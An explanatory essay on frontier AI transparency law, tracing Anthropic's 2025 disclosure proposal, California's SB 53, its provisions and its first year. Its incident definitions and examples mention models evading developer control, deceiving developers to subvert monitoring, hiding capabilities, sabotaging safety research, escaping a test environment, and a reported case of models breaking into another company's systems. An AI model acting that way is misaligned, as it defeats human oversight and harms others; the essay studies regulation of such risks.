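# Frontier AI transparency requirements: Anthropic's 2025 framework and California's SB 53

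## Where did the call for mandatory AI safety disclosure come from?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish how they assess and reduce severe risks from their models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Twelve weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed a similar law in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). Anthropic, a San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is one of the developers SB 53 covers.

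Both texts deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. SB 53 defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Much of the worry comes from their breadth, since the same model can write software and explain virology. Legislators mainly feared that a model might escape its developer's control, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

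By 2025 several developers were publishing two kinds of document about such risks. A safety framework sets out how a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what protections it applies when it finds them. A system card accompanies a particular model and summarises the tests, their results and the safeguards. Anthropic released the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to Last Week in AI Policy's *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025), and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar ones. Publishing these documents was voluntary, so a company could stop if it found disclosure inconvenient.

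### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law went well beyond disclosure. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote in 2024, covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the earlier bill's requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, reasonable measures against critical harm and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and the bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and updated the bill's scope by regulation.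 Companies that rent out computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model. Developers would have faced penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for repeat offences.

Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, listed OpenAI among the Silicon Valley opponents of Wiener's 2024 bill. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was friendlier to the bill, calling it "a promising first step", according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

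Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used and whether it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions, so a large model would face strict standards even for trivial tasks. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, but he first wanted evidence about where the technology was heading. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the veto, saying the bill would have stifled innovation, though it also called efforts to promote AI safety critical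 (CalChamber, 2024).

### "Trust but verify"

To get that evidence, Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offers principles under the motto "trust but verify" and endorses no particular bill.

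The argument is roughly that developers know more about their models than anyone else, so policy should start from what they can disclose. But they also have commercial reasons to disclose selectively, so outsiders must be able to check their claims. The report cites the tobacco and oil industries, whose internal research on the harm they caused did not reach the public in time, though it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The public was also learning little about AI. A 2024 index gave 14 major developers average scores of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about what their models do once people are using them.

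Some of the most striking evidence in the report comes from documents that companies published voluntarily. OpenAI wrote in an April 2025 system card that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic disclosed that it had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. California's experts therefore relied on disclosures that no company was required to continue, which is perhaps a better argument for a mandate than any of the historical analogies.

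Four of the recommendations matter most for what followed.

- **Disclosure.** Developers should tell the public about their safety practices, security and testing before release. Bommasani and colleagues add that disclosure alone often falls short of accountability, and that outside evaluators need access to models and legal protection for their work.
- **Incident reports.** Developers should have to report harmful events to the government, and users should be able to. The list of reportable events should start narrow, so that important reports do not drown among trivial ones, and widen with experience.
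- **Whistleblowers.** Existing protections mostly cover people who report a violation of law. An employee who sees a company release a model in breach of its own safety policy may have no violation to report, so legislators might protect good-faith warnings about risk as well. Whether to include contractors the authors leave open.
- **Thresholds.** The authors caution against deciding who is covered by generic measures of company size. A small firm can build an influential and risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, while a revenue test can sweep in a giant from another industry that is merely trying AI out. They would not rely on training compute alone either, and see it at best as a cheap first filter. Yet if the purpose is to encourage startups, they accept that an exemption for small businesses may be appropriate.

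### Anthropic's proposal of 7 July 2025

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a disclosure law before the company proposed one. In a June op-ed in the New York Times, reported by Quartz, he opposed a plan in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years and said he would prefer a federal transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state regulation. Anthropic published its proposal soon afterwards, on 7 July, and meant it to be usable at the state, national or international level.

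Anthropic's framework would cover only the largest developers of the most capable models, identified by some combination of computing power, computing cost, performance on evaluations, revenue and research spending. Anthropic gave as examples annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or research and development or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year. It asked startups to comment on the figures and wanted governments to review them periodically.

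A covered developer would have to keep a safety framework, which Anthropic calls a Secure Development Framework, explaining how it assesses and mitigates unreasonable risks. The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, as well as harm from a model that acts autonomously in ways its developer did not intend. The developer would publish the framework on its website, with reasonable redactions, and certify that it was complying. It would also publish a system card when it deployed each model, and update the card if it substantially revised the model.

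Another of Anthropic's tenets would make it illegal for a developer to make false statements about its compliance with its own framework. This would let existing whistleblower law cover employees who report such statements. California's Labor Code, like much whistleblower law, protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a disclosure reveals a violation of law. If breaking a voluntary promise is not a violation, an employee who reports it isn't protected, but making it illegal to lie about the promise would bring in the existing protection without a new whistleblower statute. The ban would also direct enforcement at deliberate misconduct rather than honest mistakes. The remaining tenet is to start with light, flexible minimum standards and let them develop as experts come to agree on good practice.

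Anthropic wanted to require disclosure before setting fixed safety standards because, it said, nobody yet knew what the standards should be. Agreeing on standards and evaluation methods could take months or years, and because testing methods go out of date within months, a law that required today's tests would soon be outdated. In the meantime, disclosure would give policymakers evidence about whether further regulation was needed. Making it mandatory would also prevent companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as their models grew more powerful.

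This argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for the company making it. Anthropic likened its proposed legal framework to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, so compliance would have been easy for it. The framework relies on developers' self-certification and requires neither outside audits nor incident reporting. In covering the proposal, Axios described transparency as a light-touch approach at a time when the Trump administration had no interest in strict rules. By 2026, however, Amodei was writing that it was time to go beyond transparency to binding regulation.

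### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

Wiener had introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. In the first half of the year, it contained protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers and startups could use cheaply. Both were among the less contested parts of SB 1047. The Senate passed this version on 28 May by 37 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill did not yet include disclosure requirements, so the unanimous vote is little evidence of support for them.

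Mandatory safety disclosure entered SB 53 on 8 July, the day after Anthropic published its proposal. Senator Scott Wiener's press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents the new provisions as drawing on the California working group's report and as turning the voluntary commitments of companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, though the timing suggests a connection to Anthropic's proposal as well. The expanded bill required developers to publish safety protocols, release a report with each new model, and notify the Attorney General of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The incident-reporting requirement follows the working group's report and is not among the tenets of Anthropic's proposal.

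A week later the bill became stricter in most respects. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its 16 July hearing, describes amendments that added yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would start only in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have to disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency, though the bill did not require them to be able to. But the committee also added a $100 million revenue threshold to exempt smaller startups.

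Then came the September amendments, which the Assembly committee says were made to address the opposition's concerns. The main changes were these:

| Provision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the fullest duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
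| Changes to who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights | Always a critical safety incident | Only if death or bodily injury results |

The July text would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to copy to have the trained model. The September text requires a report only if the theft leads to physical harm. The amendments also removed property damage from the category for loss of control. However, they broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from more than 100 people threatened with death or serious injury to more than 50.

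Of all the cuts, removing the audits conflicts most with the report that the bill was supposed to carry out. Audits were the bill's most direct means of verification, and the committee noted in its analysis that they matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Removing contractors has a related effect, because the outside specialists a developer hires to attack or audit its models lose the bill's protection if they speak up. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) concludes that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law, and the committee's account of why the amendments were made supports that view. Even so, the law made California the first American state to put incident reports and published safety frameworks into statute.

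The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, with 14 members absent, according to LegiScan. The Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The three leaders of the working group said in the signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

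### Who wanted it and who did not

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Its supporters included AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research, as well as Common Sense Media and the state's federation of labor unions. Anthropic was the first large AI company to back it, on 8 September, three days after the last amendments.

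Anthropic (2025) argued in its endorsement of SB 53 that, as models become more powerful, developers have a growing incentive to cut back on testing and disclosure, because one that spends time on testing and publishes unfavorable results may lose ground to one that does neither. A rule that binds all developers removes the advantage of cutting back first. Anthropic preferred SB 53 to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, but thought the compute threshold might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. The bill had just made updates harder by removing the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered.

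Other companies and investors objected to the state acting at all. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that many state AI bills might violate the US Constitution's Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that reach beyond the state's borders and impede interstate trade. Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* summarised their case. Clark answered for Anthropic on X. All Global News' *Anthropic Endorses California AI Safety Bill SB 53* paraphrased him as saying that the industry would soon build powerful systems and could not wait for Washington. This public advocacy is Clark's clearest role in 2025; the July proposal names no author.

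In a letter to Newsom in August 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had already signed up to a comparable European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI was concerned that several governments would ask for much the same thing in different forms. SB 53's September text partly met this request by letting the state designate federal rules that meet certain conditions, but it named no European equivalent.

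The most detailed criticism came from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which jointly opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. In a letter that the Assembly committee reprinted, they called a fine of up to $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also thought the 15-day deadline for incident reports was too rigid, because a company may not know all the facts by then. The bill partly meets both objections, since the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and a developer may amend its report later. The groups also asked that companies have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but the bill does not provide this.

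On trade secrets, the groups feared that quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments would make the state's files a target for criminals and foreign adversaries. They also disliked having to justify redactions in published documents. Legislators had already gone a long way toward meeting these concerns by making the summaries confidential, exempting them from public records requests and limiting access to officials with a specific need to know. It was still fair to ask how well the state would protect the summaries, which the wording of a bill could not settle. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, estimated that the emergency services office might need a few million dollars a year for its new work, depending on staffing.

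The trade groups' objection about company size is harder to dismiss. They said the bill should apply based on a model's risk, not its developer's revenue, and they could quote the governor's own experts in support, including their DeepSeek example. They could also have quoted Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 because it looked only at the largest models. SB 53 kept the same compute threshold and added a revenue test.

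The argument for a revenue threshold is that disclosure takes staff and money, which startups have less of. Anthropic added that smaller companies are less likely to build the most powerful models. Under SB 53, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a basic report and disclose critical safety incidents, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. Those with revenue below $500 million are exempt mainly from the safety framework and risk assessment requirements. The compute threshold leaves a larger gap, because a firm that builds a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations has no obligations under SB 53, whatever its revenue. Bommasani and colleagues had already pointed to DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling.

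## What does SB 53 require, and of whom?

SB 53's requirements for a company depend on how much computing power it used to train its models and how much revenue it has. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put most of the rules in new sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code. The whistleblower provisions are in the Labor Code, and the plan for CalCompute is in the Government Code.

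### Which companies it covers

Section 22757.11 defines a foundation model as a model with broad training data and general outputs that users can adapt to many different tasks. It becomes a frontier model if its training uses more than 10^26 operations, or single arithmetic steps. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

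Three invented companies illustrate how SB 53 classifies developers. Alder, which trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $2 billion last year, is a large frontier developer. Birch, a startup that used 2 × 10^26 operations and took in $60 million, is a frontier developer but not a large one. Cedar, a supermarket chain with revenue of $40 billion, trained a general-purpose model with 10^24 operations. It is neither, because revenue matters only above the computing threshold.

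| Under SB 53, must the company... | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| publish and follow a safety framework? | Yes | No | No |
| publish a transparency report with each new model? | Yes, with risk assessments | Yes, basic facts only | No |
| send the state summaries of risks from internal use? | Yes | No | No |
| report critical safety incidents? | Yes | Yes | No |
| avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk? | Yes | Yes | No |
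| refrain from retaliating against covered employees? | Yes | Yes | No |
| run an anonymous internal reporting channel? | Yes | No | No |
| pay a civil penalty if it breaks the transparency rules? | Yes | No | No |

Section 22757.15 provides for penalties only against large frontier developers, so Birch would face no fine under SB 53 if it hid an incident or never published its report. If a conglomerate bought Birch, the conglomerate's revenue would count towards the $500 million threshold. If Birch's own revenue exceeded that threshold, it would become a large frontier developer the following January.

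It is harder to say which real companies are in Alder's position. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. Yet Anthropic had told legislators, in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, that the bill would govern developers like itself. The Institute probably left Anthropic out because it could count only companies whose training compute was public, and SB 53 does not require developers to publish that figure. The Department of Technology must send the Legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, and it has to consider whether outsiders could verify who meets them.

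The text is also unclear about companies that modify someone else's frontier model. The trade groups that opposed the bill wanted it to state that the original developer has no obligations for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, but the final version does not say this.

### The safety framework

Under section 22757.12, a large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten matters:

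1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
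6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

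None of these is a safety standard, because the developer chooses its own thresholds, tests and mitigations. The Assembly committee's analysis describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" the developer deals with catastrophic risk. On that reading, a developer could comply with the fifth item by writing that it uses no third parties. SB 53 also doesn't prohibit releasing a dangerous model, a gap that Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) lists among the law's main weaknesses. Alder could find a serious risk, publish a summary of it and release the model anyway if its framework allowed that.

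The duty to comply gives the framework its legal force. If Alder promises outside testing before every release and then skips the testing, it has broken state law even if the model harms nobody. Before SB 53, it would only have broken a promise. The drawback is that a precise promise is now riskier to make than a vague one.

Alder must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The change can weaken the framework, and no state agency has to approve it.

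### Transparency reports and internal use

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

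SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving an outside laboratory access mainly for evaluation does not count, nor does using the model inside the company. A developer's staff could therefore use its most capable model for months before the developer had to publish a report.

Large frontier developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months unless the developer informs Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. The Assembly committee considered the summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model is released. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot compare them with what the developer publishes.

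SB 53 also prohibits any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks either. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 gives no agency a routine right to inspect that version.

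### What counts as an incident

The incident rules depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which has two parts. The first requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

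The second part is the model's conduct. It must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a larger omission is the risk that a person directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, which falls outside the definition however much damage the attack might do.

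A critical safety incident is any of these four events:

- **Compromised weights.** Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

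Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone has suffered harm. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment and does $200 million of damage to another company's computers but injures nobody. Its developer would have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

### Who receives the reports

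Section 22757.13 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that risk. The law does not require this alert to go to Cal OES, although some summaries say it does. The Assembly committee reads the law as still requiring the 15-day report to Cal OES afterwards.

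Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that accepts these reports as well as developers' incident reports and internal-use summaries. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

Internal-use summaries, incident reports and covered employees' reports are all exempt from California's Public Records Act. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report on incidents, and the Attorney General must produce one on employees' disclosures, both using only anonymised, aggregated information. If there are very few incidents, Cal OES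 may find it difficult to reveal much about them without identifying the company.

### Whistleblowers

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on which employees can safely report concerns.

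Section 1107 of the Labor Code defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under section 1107.1, a frontier developer may not use a policy or contract to stop these employees from making a protected disclosure, or punish them for making one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The section protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not disclosures to the press.

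Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to raise these concerns anonymously inside the company. The person who reports gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses at least every quarter, except where a report accuses them personally. To use the channel, an employee needs only a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if the company identifies someone who reported in good faith but cannot show reasonable cause, section 1107.1 gives that person no claim for retaliation.

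The burden of proof favours employees. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, has to show that a protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. An employee who wins may recover attorney's fees.

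The whistleblower protections are weaker on remedies. The Institute for Law & AI says the state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which would hardly deter one with revenue above $500 million. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* criticizes the new provisions for omitting compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts litigation over what employees can recover. But SB 53 preserves remedies under other state laws, and the Institute expects that an employee who sues could obtain damages.

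#### Is the protection too narrow?

The most common complaint is about who counts as a covered employee. In December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press reported that the definition excludes thousands of junior and mid-level staff, along with freelancers, temporary workers and board members. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy had both supported early drafts and were disappointed by the result. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that if too many people had whistleblower protections, more people might use them unfairly against companies. He also took the companies' concern about their trade secrets seriously.

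The definition of "covered employee" may be broader than these critics think. The Labor Code's whistleblower provisions also count a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident when it causes only property damage. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the term could therefore include anyone who works on information security, though a court might limit it to a small safety team.

Employees outside the definition are still protected by section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 expressly preserves. That section covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. Because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large frontier developer to breach its own safety framework, an engineer in any department can report such a breach to the state with legal protection. Section 1102.5 does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

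Contractors appear to be in a worse position. The Institute for Law & AI reads section 1102.5 as covering only employees, though some contractors who work full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are employees. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an otherwise useful explainer, wrongly lists contractors among those the new provisions protect.

The San Francisco Public Press also reported that employees are mostly unprotected until harm has occurred. This appears to be a misreading. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that list helps determine which employees are covered, while section 1107.1 protects warnings about a danger. Wiener's answer, "I think it would be before or after", was hesitant but correct. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy objected that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk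 might cause. The law requires only reasonable cause, not proof, but she has a point about the threshold. If an employee expects a model to kill 20 people, that risk is not catastrophic under the law's definition. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant danger to even one person.

Existing California law generally did not cover dangers that were legal, the gap that the governor's working group had pointed to. The trade groups nonetheless argued that the provisions were unnecessary because existing law already covered AI companies, and that terms such as "specific and substantial danger" were too subjective. The Substack essay *More on SB 53* warned of serious side-effects. The stronger objection may be that a warning can produce no action, because, as the Institute for Law & AI observes, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company's conduct is dangerous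 but lawful.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not comply with its own framework. The amount depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Some accounts give a limit of $10 million, which comes from an earlier draft of the law. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, but employees can bring their own retaliation cases under the Labor Code.

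A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company that could face it. Penalties for several violations could add up, but SB 53 has no rule for counting violations.

### CalCompute

The remaining part of SB 53 concerns access to computing power. Universities cannot afford to do research on the scale of the large developers, so the Assembly committee hoped that a public computing cluster would help them study advanced models independently. Section 11546.8 of the Government Code only sets up a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster. The Secretary of Government Operations chooses eight members, the Speaker of the Assembly chooses three labor representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee chooses three public-interest representatives.

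The consortium's plan is due by 1 January 2027 and must cover the cluster's costs, funding, governance and users, as well as California's existing computing facilities. CalCompute would have to own and host its cloud platform, within the University of California if possible. None of this takes effect until the state appropriates money for it.

California did not provide the money in its 2026 budget. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May lists five items for the Government Operations Agency, and CalCompute is not among them. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, invited candidates for all 14 seats but said that appointments required an appropriation.

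An independent organisation already working with the agency then formed a consortium with the agency's approval, the consortium's director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop in *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and is surveying which institutions have computing capacity, which need it and how they could share it. It expects to report by 1 January, the date in the statute. However, it is a volunteer substitute for the body that SB 53 describes, and the Legislature has no obligation to act on its findings.

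In November 2026, the Government Operations Agency recommended that California establish a publicly owned CalCompute, partly so that independent researchers could test advanced models. According to StateScoop, the agency proposed funding it with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations. SB 53 does not require developers to hire these organisations, so the funding would probably depend on another of the state's November proposals, mandatory independent testing. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes that proposal, which legislators have yet to enact.

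## How did the law fare in its first year, and is disclosure enough?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and developers published safety frameworks. That summer, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, but the state concluded that the law did not require a report. California then sued OpenAI under older laws and began planning rules that go well beyond disclosure.

### What developers published

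Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by their capabilities in each area. Much of it came from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic kept as a separate, voluntary document that may go further than the law or differ from it. SB 53 therefore appears to require Anthropic to comply only with the Frontier Compliance Framework.

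Anthropic again argued that a law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the best available test of that argument. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment. For each material change, such as a "must" that became a "may", Zhu checked whether the developer said in its changelog or announcement that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

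Eight of the twelve revisions came with a changelog or announcement. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 64 percent failed the test. When Zhu gave developers credit for mentioning the general area of a change, 30 percent still failed. Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers failed to identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research once included a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

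Disclosure did not improve after SB 53 took effect. The share of unidentified changes was 60 percent in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, and the exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the classification and Zhu was the only human to check it. Two other models produced a similar pattern on a sample.

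Anthropic's own record is mixed. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, it explained at length why it was loosening some commitments, but by Zhu's stricter test it failed to identify 58 of 86 material changes. It moved its security audit commitments to the compliance framework without telling readers where they had gone, though the move may have given them more legal force. The compliance framework's changelog describes four versions up to July 2026, but readers cannot check it because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts. However, Anthropic is the only developer that publishes marked-up copies showing every edit, which it has done for five of its seven revisions of the voluntary policy.

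xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. The latest, in June 2026, made 44 material changes, and more than half of them weakened, removed or moved a commitment. If xAI was a large frontier developer by then and this was its SB 53 framework, the law required it to publish a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but not to list what they changed. Zhu proposes that they list every change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This amendment would add little work and make it much harder to abandon a commitment quietly.

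### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first with "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, though it said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

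Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the system card. Based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, OpenAI believed the model lacked long-range autonomy, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

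The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling has settled the dispute. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards.

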